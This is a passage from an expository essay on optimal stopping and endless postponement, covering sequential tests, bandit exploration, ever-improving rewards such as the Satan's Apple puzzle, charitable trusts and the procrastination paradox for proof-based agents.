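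Wald's test sets no limit on how many reports the agent may read. The reports could cancel out forever, although the probability of that is zero, and the chance that the agent needs more than 20 of them is about one in 740. An agent that has read more than 50 reports has paid more than perfect information was worth at the start. If neither project leads by three, it should still read another, because it can't recover the money it has spent and the next few reports are worth as much as they would have been on the first day. Hay and colleagues use a similar example to show that an optimal agent can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth.

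### When one more look cannot be worth its cost

A simpler rule, stopping when the next observation is worth less than it costs, tends to end learning too early. Hay and colleagues call this rule the *myopic policy*. Suppose the agent starts out 90% confident in project A. A single report naming B would lower its confidence to 69%, and it would still fund A, so one report alone is worth nothing and the myopic agent doesn't read it. But two reports naming B would lower its confidence to 36%, and it would switch. If the agent reads one report, and a second only if the first names B, its expected utility rises by 0.028 at an average cost of 0.013.

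The first report in the example also shows that information can change an agent's beliefs without, by itself, changing what the agent does. An agent that measures its progress by how much it has learned can therefore keep gathering information long after its choice has settled. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) characterises exactly when the amount of information gained agrees with its value for the decision.

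The myopic rule can stop learning too early, but not too late. Hay and colleagues prove that if it recommends another look, the optimal policy does too. They also prove that stopping now is optimal if the myopic rule would stop now and in every situation the agent could later reach.

That condition never holds in Wald's test, because the reports can always bring the agent back to even odds, where the next one is worth 0.3 again. It does hold if each observation is certain to move the agent's estimate less than the one before. Hay and colleagues' example has one option with a known chance of success and another whose chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After n trials of the unknown option, one more can shift the estimate only by an amount of order 1/n. The optimal policy then makes at most 1/(4c) − 3 trials in any run, which is 22 at c = 0.01.

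Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, derive a limit of the same kind for an agent that has to travel to its reward, such as an animal moving between food sources or a robot choosing a target. The agent starts on a line with a reward of known value K at one end and a reward of unknown value at the other. It observes the unknown reward at regular intervals, and each observation has a random error with standard deviation σ. The agent incurs a penalty d per unit of time until it collects a reward, and a further penalty for moving, which rises with the square of its effort. It can change direction at any time, and the process ends only when it collects a reward.

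After j observations, the agent's best estimate of the unknown reward is their average. Before it makes observation j + 1, it knows how much its estimate is likely to move: the change has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ/√(j(j + 1)). The observation is worth most when the estimate equals K, because any change then alters which reward looks better. If the estimate rises, the agent gains by taking the unknown reward, and if it falls, the agent takes K and loses nothing. On average this is worth

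σ / √(2πj(j + 1)).

If the estimate differs from K, a small change in it does not alter the choice, so the observation is worth less. The formula therefore gives the largest possible gain from observation j + 1, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/j.

The agent loses dτ by waiting for another observation, where τ is the time between observations. If it commits immediately, it loses at most C in reaching the reward it prefers. Wang and colleagues prove that once the largest possible gain is no more than dτ − C, the agent can ignore all later observations without loss. They prove this by working backwards from the last scheduled observation, which is possible because the gain only shrinks from then on.

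Suppose σ is 10 and the agent loses nothing in reaching either reward but loses 1 by waiting for each observation. The fourth observation can be worth up to 1.15, but the fifth at most 0.89, so learning ends by the fourth. If the agent loses only 0.1 by waiting, the 40th observation can be worth 0.101 and the 41st only 0.0985, so learning ends by the 40th. Reducing the loss from waiting to a tenth makes the longest possible period of learning ten times as long, unlike in Wald's test. In Wang and colleagues' example, σ is 0.5, and the agent loses 0.05 by waiting for each observation and about 0.025 in reaching its reward, so it can ignore everything after the eighth observation.

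The theorem assumes a fixed schedule of observations, so in a sense the model already has an end, but the schedule's length does not affect when the agent stops learning. An agent with a million observations to come stops at the same point as one with a hundred. It then collects a reward before the next observation would have arrived, because reaching a reward takes less time than waiting for an observation.

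Wang and colleagues conclude that a rational agent cannot remain undecided indefinitely to gather information. They assume, among other things, that the errors have the same spread throughout, that the agent's movement does not depend on its beliefs, and that the agent loses less by reaching a reward than by waiting for an observation. An agent far from both rewards may not meet this last condition, since more observations will arrive while it travels. In that case, the theorem does not limit how long the agent can remain undecided, although the agent may still stop learning early.

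Their simulations show delay well within such limits. In one, the known reward is 1 and the agent makes up to three observations. If it estimates the unknown reward at 1.90 after the second observation, it goes straight there. If the estimate is 0.85, it drifts towards the known reward but doesn't collect it until after the third observation. Across a larger set of runs, delay was most common when the difference between the two rewards was small relative to the errors and the penalty for waiting was small.

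In another simulation, the observations become more accurate as the agent approaches the unknown reward. The agent may then move towards that reward to get better information, even though it currently expects the known one to be better. An observer who inferred the agent's preferences from its direction of travel would get them wrong.

### Agents without a single probability

All these agents assign a definite probability to each possibility. Some uncertainty seems too deep for that, and many economists model it with a range of probabilities instead. An *ambiguity-averse* agent evaluates each plan using the probability in its range that makes the plan look worst.

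Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, studied how such an agent learns before an irreversible choice. In their model, decisive evidence may turn up for one of the two possibilities but never for the other. Suppose the holder of the fund is looking for proof that A is the right project. If it is, proof turns up at a rate of 10% a day, and if B is right, it never does. Funding the right project is worth 1, funding the wrong one is worth 0, and each day of searching costs 0.01. The longer the agent searches in vain, the less likely A becomes. They show that an agent with a single probability should give up when the probability of A has fallen to the daily cost divided by the daily rate of discovery, which is 10% here. An agent that starts at 50% reaches this point after 22 days and then funds B.

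Now suppose the agent will commit only to a range of 30% to 70% for the probability that A is right. By Auster and colleagues' formulas, the plan with the best guaranteed result is to search for 21 days and then fund B. The agent's main worry at the start is a long search for proof that doesn't exist. But by day 21 the range has fallen to between 5% and 22%, and its main worry is now funding B when A is right, so it judges the plan by the top of the range. At 22%, searching is still worthwhile, so the agent continues until the top of the range reaches 10%, on day 30.

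An agent that foresees this has reason to stop searching earlier. In Auster and colleagues' solution, it sometimes stops at random, well before an ordinary agent would. With these figures, it has a just over 2% chance of funding B each day between about day 3 and day 9, or roughly 14% in all if no proof turns up. The random stopping hedges by making the agent's prospects during this period the same whichever project is right. If it does not stop in those days, it searches until day 30. The same agent can therefore look either hasty or indecisive.

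Ambiguity lengthens this search, but the agent would search forever only if its range of probabilities for A included 100%. If the top of the range were 99%, 68 days of fruitless searching would still lower it to 10%.

*Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) reaches a different result for agents whose later judgments never conflict with their earlier plans. The agent can bet on an urn with known odds or on one with ambiguous odds, and can first pay to learn about the ambiguous urn. More ambiguity makes the agent sample for longer, but only up to a threshold. Beyond that, it bets on the known urn without sampling at all. An agent more averse to ambiguity will therefore not necessarily wait longer.

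### Exploration that ends too soon or never ends

In these examples, looking and acting are separate. When an agent can learn about its options only by trying them, as a doctor may with new treatments, the standard model is the *bandit problem*, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. The agent repeatedly chooses among several arms with unknown average payoffs. Each pull yields both a payoff and information about that arm, so there is no terminal action. Hay and colleagues point out that bandit algorithms therefore have no rule for stopping, which makes them a poor guide for a program that must stop simulating and choose a move. In a bandit problem, the question is instead when the agent stops exploring and settles on one arm.

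John Gittins proved in 1979 that if the agent discounts later payoffs by a constant factor and the arms are independent, the best policy is to score each arm using only that arm's own record and always pull the arm with the highest score. No such score exists in general for an agent that examines its options first and then makes a single choice. In an example from Hay and colleagues, the agent has two uncertain options and a third whose value it knows, and the option it should examine first depends on that known value.

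The best policy in a bandit problem can settle on the wrong arm permanently. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example. One action always pays ½. The other may start paying 1 forever at some unknown step, and pays 0 until then. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the second action will never pay and a 25% chance that it pays from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should try the second action at the beginning, because trying it once is worth an average of at least 0.5875 per step, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

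Suppose the agent tries the second action again at step 100 and still gets 0. The chance that it will ever pay is now 1 in 103. Even if an action that ever pays were certain to start at the next step, another try would be worth at most 0.455, less than the ½ from the first action, so the agent goes back to the first action and never explores again. In about 1 in 103 such cases this is a mistake, and the agent gets ½ at every step when it could eventually have had 1. In this example, another try can be worthwhile only if the chance that the action ever pays is above (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 9% at γ = 0.9 and 0.1% at γ = 0.999. A more patient agent explores for longer and is wrong less often, but any agent that discounts at a constant rate will accept some risk of error.

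One can instead require the agent to be *asymptotically optimal* in the strong sense, which means that in every environment a computer could simulate, the value of its policy eventually approaches the best value still attainable from where it is. Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent must keep trying everything forever. If it ever stopped trying some course of action, there would be a possible environment that matches everything it has seen, but in which one more try would bring the maximum reward from then on. The agent would fall short forever in that environment, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The proof assumes that the agent's real environment does not offer near-maximal rewards forever.

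This is dangerous if some of the things the agent could try are fatal. If an action it can take repeatedly has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 500 is less than 1%. Because the agent never stops trying everything, Cohen and colleagues conclude that with probability 1 it is either destroyed or ends up in a position where it can no longer destroy itself, which they call being incapacitated. Known asymptotically optimal agents explore less and less often, but this does not help because they still explore infinitely often.

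Much research on learning agents avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Without that assumption, an agent must accept that some of its questions will go unanswered. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. They think it reasonable that AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment and maximises its expected reward, may eventually stop exploring.

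They also propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough from exploring, it lets a mentor, possibly a human, choose the action. The probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero over time, and in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. Mentee is not guaranteed to find the best policy, and its safety while exploring depends on whether the mentor avoids fatal acts.

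## Growing resources and no best time to act

Information about the two projects can never be worth more than 0.5 to the holder of the fund, so an agent that spends resources on learning eventually knows enough to act. The value of growth has no such limit. If the reward for acting keeps rising while the agent waits, acting on any given date may be worse than acting on the next, even though never acting is worse than acting on any date.

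### Buttons and wine

Suppose an agent can press a button only once. Pressing it at step t yields t units of utility, and never pressing it yields 0. If the agent doesn't discount future utility, no step is best, because pressing one step later always yields one unit more. An agent that waits whenever waiting one more step would yield more will wait forever and get 0.

A fixed penalty per step always ends a search for information, but it doesn't necessarily end the waiting here. If each step of waiting to press the button carries a penalty of 0.4, the agent still gains 0.6 by pressing one step later, and if it never presses, the penalties add up forever.

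The reward need not be large either. Suppose pressing the button at step t gives a reward of 1 − (1/2)^t, which is 0.5 at step 1, 0.75 at step 2 and 0.999 at step 10. Waiting beyond step 10 can add at most another 0.001. At every step, the agent still gets slightly more by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it never presses the button.

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a version that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. In it, a bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever, whereas an ordinary fine wine improves for some years and then goes bad, so it has a best day for drinking. Someone who knew when they would die could open the EverBetter Wine on their last day, but a drinker who will live forever has no best day to open it.

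### When a best stopping time exists

Let Yₙ be the payoff from stopping at step n, and Y∞ the payoff from never stopping. Two standard conditions together guarantee that some stopping rule is optimal. The *hindsight condition* is

E[sup Yₙ] < ∞,

where sup Yₙ is the highest payoff available at any step. It means that someone who could see the whole future and choose the best moment would still expect only a finite payoff. The *limit condition* is

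lim sup Yₙ ≤ Y∞ with probability 1.

It means that, for any fixed margin, there is a time after which the payoff from stopping never exceeds the payoff from never stopping by more than that margin.

*Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter of *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, uses these conditions to show that the house seller has a best rule for when to sell. No offer exceeds 1, so even a seller who knew every future offer would have a finite expected payoff. The total cost of waiting grows without limit, so the payoff from selling very late approaches minus infinity, which is also the payoff from never selling.

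The button that pays t breaks the hindsight condition because hindsight has infinite value. It also breaks the limit condition because its payoffs rise without limit as the agent waits, while never pressing pays 0. The bounded button satisfies the hindsight condition because it never pays more than 1, but it breaks the limit condition because its payoffs approach 1 as the agent waits, while never pressing pays 0. EverBetter Wine also breaks the limit condition, and it breaks the hindsight condition if the pleasure of drinking it grows without limit.

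A gamble can violate the hindsight condition while still meeting the limit condition. Suppose a player starts with 1 unit and may toss a fair coin as often as they like. Heads triples the winnings, and tails ends the game with nothing. Each toss multiplies the expected winnings by 1.5, so tossing once more always looks better than stopping. The limit condition holds because tails will eventually come up and the payoff will fall to 0, which is also the payoff from never stopping. But a player with hindsight would stop just before the first tails, winning 3ᵏ with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so their expected winnings are infinite.

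In the previous section, the myopic rule never called for another look when the agent should stop. That guarantee assumes an optimal rule exists. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, another chapter of the textbook, notes that in two standard examples with no optimal rule, the myopic rule always calls for continuing and is the worst rule of all.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The fund with γ = 1 and no growth fails the limit condition, because spending at any time yields 0.5 and never spending yields 0, yet spending today is optimal. In *Existence of Optimal Stopping Rules for Rewards Related to S_n/n*, Siegmund, Simons and Feder studied payoffs like the proportion of heads in the coin-tossing problem. They found it easier to prove directly that an optimal rule exists than to check the hindsight condition.

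An optimal rule also does not always lead to action. The government could follow the best policy for the canal and never build it, because the benefits might never reach the threshold.

### A fund that outgrows its risks

Now let the fund grow by a proportion g at each step, with a chance h that the agent loses it. Spending a fund of size 1 has an expected utility of 0.5, and a larger fund does proportionately more good. A plan to spend at step n is then worth

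0.5 × mⁿ, where m = γ(1 + g)(1 − h).

Waiting one step multiplies the expected value of spending by the *growth factor* m, which combines all the effects of waiting. If m is below 1, the agent should spend at once. If m is exactly 1, all dates are equally good. If m exceeds 1, each date is better than the one before, and no date is best.

With growth of 5% and a hazard of 2%, m is about 1.02 at γ = 0.99 and just under 1 at γ = 0.97. The table shows what different plans are worth to the two agents.

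| Planned step for spending | Chance that the fund lasts until then | Expected utility at γ = 0.99 | Expected utility at γ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 36% | 1.26 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 13% | 3.2 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 1 in 24,000 | 5,300 | 0.20 |

An agent with a discount factor below about 0.972 should spend everything today, while one with a higher discount factor can improve any plan by postponing it. An agent that doesn't discount at all has a reason to keep waiting as long as the hazard is below 4.8%.

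Under a constant hazard h per step, the fund lasts n steps with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. An agent that keeps waiting will therefore lose the fund with probability 1. At a hazard of 2%, the fund is more likely than not to be gone by step 35. The expected utility of acting later can still keep rising because the few funds that survive become enormous. Only about one fund in 24,000 lasts 500 steps, but by then it has grown to about 39 billion times its original size.

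Like the coin gamble, this fund violates the hindsight condition but satisfies the limit condition. The failure takes a different form if the hazard shrinks quickly. For example, if the hazard starts at 2% and halves at every step, an agent that always waits has a 96% chance of never losing the fund, in which case the fund keeps growing but does no good.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) present the same kind of trade as a series of offers. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is below 1 in 10²¹.

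This series is finite, so an agent that maximises expected years of life has a best policy, which is to accept every trade. A deadline likewise gives the fund a best date to spend, but the agent may still be unlikely to achieve anything. If it must spend by step 100, its best plan at γ = 0.99 is to wait until step 100, although it then has only a 13% chance of ever spending. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, a forum discussion, describes a bettor called Bob who stakes all his money in each of 100 rounds. Bob will almost certainly lose everything, but he endorses the policy because the rare win is so large, and he is annoyed that he can't continue when time runs out.

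### Steady growth and proportional growth

The fund has no best date only because it grows in proportion to its size. For the burglar in the first section, whose average haul stays the same, the growth factor at a fortune of x is 0.9 × (1 + 1/x). It falls as the fortune rises and reaches 1 at the retirement point of 9.

The online essay *An optimal stopping paradox* overlooks this difference. It imagines a company whose value grows by a constant amount each year, with a constant risk of failure, and argues that the owner faces the same problem at every moment and so must either sell at once or never sell. But the problem changes, because the owner has more to lose as the company grows. Suppose the company gains $1 million a year and has a 2% yearly risk of failure. Once it is worth $50 million, the expected loss from failure is $1 million a year, which cancels the growth, so the owner should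 sell in year 50. The essay considers planning this sale in advance but calls it irrational to carry out the plan, even though selling is the best choice when the date arrives. Discounting at 2% a year would move the sale up to year 25.

An agent that can start again after a loss should keep accumulating for longer before it stops. *Applications. Markov Models* analyses a case in which a failure wipes out the agent's fortune but the agent can build another, and each step has a fixed cost. With gains that average 1, a 10% chance of failure per step and a cost of 0.1 per step, the best target fortune is 22, compared with 9 for the burglar. Lowering the cost to 0.01 raises the target to 45. The target is still finite because the gains don't grow with the fortune.

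### Trumped

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) ask whether an agent that ruins itself in an ever-better problem has made a mistake. In their puzzle "Trumped", Donald is in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so Donald accepts. As his day in Hell ends, God offers him two more days in Heaven in exchange for one more day in Hell. God repeats the offer every day and Donald always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell.

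If Donald stopped after n deals, he would have n days in Hell and 2n in Heaven, a net gain of n days. The puzzle therefore has the same structure as the button that pays t, but with a worse penalty for never stopping. Arntzenius and colleagues think that Donald's error is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. They add that the story omits what happens if he declines, so we can't tell from it which deals he ought to take.

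An agent at the button can make the same error. If it foresees that it will otherwise wait forever, it should press now. But foresight doesn't settle when to press. Suppose the agent expects to press at step 101. It should then wait at step 100. When step 101 arrives, it should press only if it would otherwise never press. But an agent that reached step 102 without having pressed would have the same reason to press then, and if it expects to do so, it should wait at step 101. No pattern of choices is best at every step for an agent that predicts its later choices correctly. (A related puzzle in logic arises for agents that rely on proofs about their later selves.)

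### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius and colleagues then describe a case in which looking ahead does not help. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible.

Satan asks Eve to consider piece 1. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, she can add piece 1 without penalty. If she takes infinitely many others, God will expel her anyway, so she may as well take piece 1 too. Taking piece 1 is therefore better whatever she does about the rest. The same is true of every piece, so Eve takes them all and God expels her from the Garden.

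The argument fails if Eve has to choose all her pieces at once. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her choice with choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe. If green trousers go better than any others with every combination of shoes and shirt, the best outfit must include them, because changing into them would improve any outfit without them. This proof assumes there is a best outfit. Eve has no best set of pieces, since she can add one more to any finite set. She isn't obliged to take any particular piece, and should choose some large finite number of them.

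The case is harder when Eve decides about one piece at a time. What she should do depends on how her present choice affects her later ones. If she believes that taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. If she can bind herself, she can commit to taking only the first million pieces. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she can't bind herself and is sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece, and so to get herself expelled.

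Resolving to stop after a million pieces doesn't help Eve, because the next piece will still be worth taking and nothing will prevent her from changing her mind. To make the conclusion easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so the best thing he can do for Eve is recommend piece 37. The advisers are all rational and well-meaning, but they have no way to coordinate.

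Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that such misfortune doesn't show that the agent was irrational. Eve suffers because she lacks the ability to make her present choice control her later ones. Ulysses needed that ability because he expected the Sirens to distort his values, but Eve needs it even though her values never change.

### Can a sequence of rational choices be irrational?

Some philosophers reply that rationality applies to whole plans as well as to single choices. On this view, Eve's series of choices is irrational even if each choice is rational by itself, because she could have followed a plan that kept her in the Garden. Arntzenius and colleagues answer that people only face particular decisions at particular times, so a rule about the whole series gives Eve no reason to refuse the piece in front of her.

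Another of their examples makes this answer harder to accept. Fred must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. He always says "0" and wins nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that if Fred could have formed an intention at the start to say "1", and this would have made him more likely to win, he was irrational not to form it. On this view, the fault lies in a single decision, but it also follows that a plan can be worth forming even when it isn't binding.

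Intentions would also help Eve if she needed a good reason to abandon them. In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) considers when it is rational to revise an earlier intention in everyday cases where many acts, each almost harmless, together do serious harm. If Eve plans to stop after a million pieces, she learns nothing new before the next one, so a rule against changing plans without new information would require her to stop. Arntzenius and colleagues would say that the extra apple is reason enough to change her plan.

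A clear advantage of the view that plans matter is that it rules out the plan of never pressing the button, which is worse than every alternative. But it doesn't determine when to press, because the plan to press at step 100 is worse than the plan to press at step 101.

A different reply uses evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an act by what it would be evidence for. If adviser 37 thinks the other advisers are like him, refusing his piece is evidence that they will refuse theirs. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reasoning because his refusal wouldn't cause theirs. An agent at the button could similarly take waiting now as a sign that it will always wait, and so press at once. It would avoid ruin but collect only the smallest reward.

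The dispute also affects the *money pump*, a standard argument in decision theory. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader could repeatedly charge them a small fee to exchange what they have for something they prefer, until they had no money left. Many philosophers conclude that such preferences are irrational. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, point out that agents like Eve can be exploited in the same way, although their preferences have no obvious defect. They examine several responses, including binding, and conclude that if these fail, money pump arguments are invalid.

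### Binding

An agent that binds itself to spend the fund at step 100 cannot postpone the decision forever. At γ = 0.99 its plan is worth 3.2, compared with 0.5 for spending today and 0 for always waiting. Some later step would have been worth more, but that is true of any step the agent could choose, so there is no best one.

Eve needs an extremely reliable way to bind herself. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the point that even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, would be too high, because over infinitely many pieces she would be certain to take infinitely many. The holder of the fund can manage with a much less reliable commitment, because it has to carry out its plan only once, after which the money is gone. If it had a 10% chance of breaking its commitment at step 100, it would still spend the money 90% of the time,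 provided the fund had lasted until then. If the agent would otherwise wait forever, a small fixed chance of spending by mistake at each step can even help, since it gives the agent some chance of doing good.

If an agent is still learning, binding itself in advance to both a date and a project gives up the option value of choosing between A and B later. It can reduce this loss by committing only to a deadline for spending, so that it can still choose the project later or act sooner if a trial gives a clear result.

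### Bounded utility

If the good that the fund can do has an upper limit, a constant hazard eventually outweighs growth. Suppose a fund of size x yields 50x/(x + 99). A fund of size 1 still yields 0.5, but no fund can yield more than 50. With g = 5%, h = 2% and γ = 0.99, the best plan is to spend at step 84, when the fund will be about 60 times its original size. This plan is worth 1.49, although the fund has only an 18% chance of lasting that long.

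The limit on utility satisfies the hindsight condition, and the hazard satisfies the limit condition. A limit on utility isn't enough without a hazard or discounting, as the bounded button shows. Changing the limit affects the timing only moderately. If the fund could do up to 500 units of good, again starting from 0.5, the agent should wait about 47 steps longer.

The limit is harder to justify. Arntzenius and colleagues would rather not require rational agents to have one, because some coherent people don't seem to. They imagine Methuselah, who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any nonzero chance, however small, of enough extra years of life. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory of value *timid* if, beyond some point, no increase in the payoff could justify a slight reduction in its probability. They call a theory *reckless* if it implies that any certain good is worth trading for an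 arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. They show that every theory is timid or reckless, unless it allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

An agent that ranks prospects by expected value is timid exactly when value has an upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity hard to accept for a good such as saving lives, where saving many more seems much better. They also argue that a timid theory can make the best act depend on events in distant parts of space and time that the agent can't affect. Yet reckless theories conflict with plausible principles about when one prospect is better than another, and they rank any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite payoff. Limiting utility can tell an agent when to act, but an agent that adopts a limit only for that reason has changed what it values.

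### Satisficing and random stopping

A *satisficer* acts as soon as the result is good enough. This works well with the bounded button, since pressing at step 7 gets the agent 0.992 and no strategy could add another 0.01. For rewards with a limit, Arntzenius and colleagues suggest choosing a very large number, which comes very close to the limit. If the reward has no limit, the agent can only rank dates as better or worse or choose an arbitrary standard, unless a practical purpose supplies one. For example, if the holder of the fund wants to build a hospital that costs ten times what the fund now has, 48 steps of 5% growth would be enough, and the fund has a 38% chance of lasting that long.

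The agent can also choose when to act at random. If it presses the button that pays t with a probability of 1% at each step, it is certain to press eventually and gets 100 on average. With a probability of 0.1% it gets 1,000 on average, so there is no best probability. Some random rules have an infinite expected payoff. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and presses the first time it gets heads. Each toss adds 1 to the expected payoff, because from one toss to the next the reward doubles and the chance that the agent presses at that step halves. But the agent gets 2 half the time, and has only a 1 in 512 chance of getting more than 1,000.

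With γ = 0.99, an agent that spends the growing fund with a probability of 2% at each step has an expected utility of 6.0 and a 50% chance of spending the fund before losing it. Lowering the probability to 1.8% makes the expected utility infinite but reduces the chance of ever spending to 48%. An agent that cared only about expected utility would prefer the 1.8% rule because of outcomes so rare that it will almost certainly never see them.

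An agent that still wants as much utility as possible can't rely on satisficing or chance alone to make it act. Even when the hospital fund is large enough or the coin lands heads, waiting one more step still looks better. The agent needs either a way to bind itself to its rule or a goal that more money would not advance.

### Charitable trusts and patient philanthropy

Trustees of a charitable trust can face the same choice. Landesman (1995), in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, describes the dilemma of altruists who want to do as much good as possible but face an endless series of ever better options. If the trust's growth factor stays above 1, closing it later would always do more good.

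Some founders bind their trustees to a closing date. NCFP's *Alternatives to Perpetuity* (2005), a guide for foundations, calls this date a *sunset* and says it is usually written into the trust document or the bylaws. According to the guide, few foundations find the decision to close easy, and many spend months or years on it. The guide recommends that every foundation consider spending all its money, though it says most should not do so.

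The postponed splurge that Koopmans found in growth theory has a similar cause. Suppose population grows by 1% a year and capital also earns 1%. If the planner postpones a burst of consumption for a year, the savings grow just enough to give each person in the larger population the same benefit. The total benefit is then 1% greater, so for a planner who values everyone equally, m is 1.01. A 1% yearly chance that the society will end would lower m to just under 1, and the planner would no longer gain by postponing.

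*Patient philanthropy* means investing money now in order to give more later. Its supporters point to investment returns and to what donors may learn in the meantime. Critics reply that good opportunities become more expensive as people grow richer, and that later trustees may misuse the money or lose interest in its purpose. Learning adds option value, while the other considerations affect the growth factor. With g = 5%, h = 2% and γ = 0.99, waiting is favoured by 1.9% a year. If the cost of doing the same good rises by 2% a year, m falls to 0.999 and the donor should give now. An extra 2% yearly chance that trustees will abandon the donor's purpose would have the same effect. Few donors can forecast these rates accurately enough to know whether to wait or give now, especially over centuries.

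Moller expects cheap ways of preventing deaths to run out, which implies that the growth factor will eventually drop below 1. A donor who accepts this has a best date to give, but it may be very distant. If the 1.9% advantage lasted for 200 years and then disappeared, the best plan would be to give in year 200, and the fund would have a 1.8% chance of lasting until then.

Most foundations can also avoid the all-or-nothing choice by giving some of their money every year. This makes no difference if every dollar given in a year does the same amount of good, because each dollar would still do more good later. But a foundation usually funds its best opportunities first, so the more it gives in one year, the less the last dollar achieves. Suppose that doubling a year's giving always adds the same amount of good. The best policy is then to give away a fraction 1 − γ(1 − h) of the fund each year,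 whatever the growth rate. At γ = 0.99 and h = 2%, this is about 3%. The remaining fund changes by the factor m each year, so if m is above 1, the foundation gives away more every year and its endowment still grows. An outsider could not then conclude from the growing endowment alone that the foundation was putting off its work.

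## Leaving the act to a later self

The agents in the previous section kept waiting because acting later was worth more. An agent that gains nothing by waiting can also wait forever, if it is sure its later self will act. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step.

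*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes how such an agent might reason. If it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have found an argument that the button will be pressed even later. Either way, it concludes, the button will be pressed, so it can safely do nothing now. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

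This is the *procrastination paradox*. The agent has no present bias, and pressing is worth the same at every step. As with the fund at γ = 1, the agent puts the wrong value on waiting, but here it does so through an argument that looks valid.

### A chain of proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 note *The Procrastination Paradox* gives a precise version of this problem for agents that act on formal proofs. A *theory* here is a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. The usual starting point is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A theory is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction, and *sound* if everything it proves about the whole numbers is true.

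We can treat the agent at each step as a separate agent, with agent n acting at step n and using a theory Tₙ. Every agent presses the button unless its theory proves that some later agent will press it. We also assume that each theory proves the next one sound. Agent n can then reason as follows.

1. Agent n + 1 will either press the button or not.
2. If it presses, a later agent than n has pressed.
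3. If it doesn't press, then by its rule Tₙ₊₁ has proved that some agent after n + 1 will press.
4. Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so some agent after n + 1 really will press.
5. In both cases, some agent later than n will press the button.

Tₙ proves that a later agent will press, so agent n does nothing. The same argument works for every n, so no agent ever presses, and every theory in the chain has proved something false.

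The note credits the general theorem to Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. It covers any endless chain of theories that a computer could list, where each theory includes Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound. Every theory in such a chain has only *nonstandard models*. A model is a structure in which all of a theory's theorems hold. The standard model of arithmetic contains just 0, 1, 2 and so on, while a nonstandard model has extra "numbers" that come after all of these.

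In the button example, Tₙ proves that some later agent presses. But for any particular step, Tₙ also proves that the agent at that step does not press, because Tₙ can verify that this agent has found a proof that a later one will. These theorems can all be true only if an agent presses at one of the extra numbers, after infinitely many ordinary steps.

The agent is certain that the button will be pressed, but on a date later than every date that will ever arrive. The theory may be consistent, so the agent may never derive a contradiction that reveals its mistake. An agent that completely trusts an endless line of successors must have some false beliefs, and here one of them is that someone will press the button.

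### Trusting a successor less

The agents can't safely share a single theory that proves its own soundness. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that any such theory is inconsistent, so it can prove that any act is safe. A chain of theories can fail in the same way. Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* shows that if each theory consists only of Peano arithmetic and the assumption that the next theory is sound, all of them are inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed a more careful chain that is consistent, but by the theorem it can't be sound.

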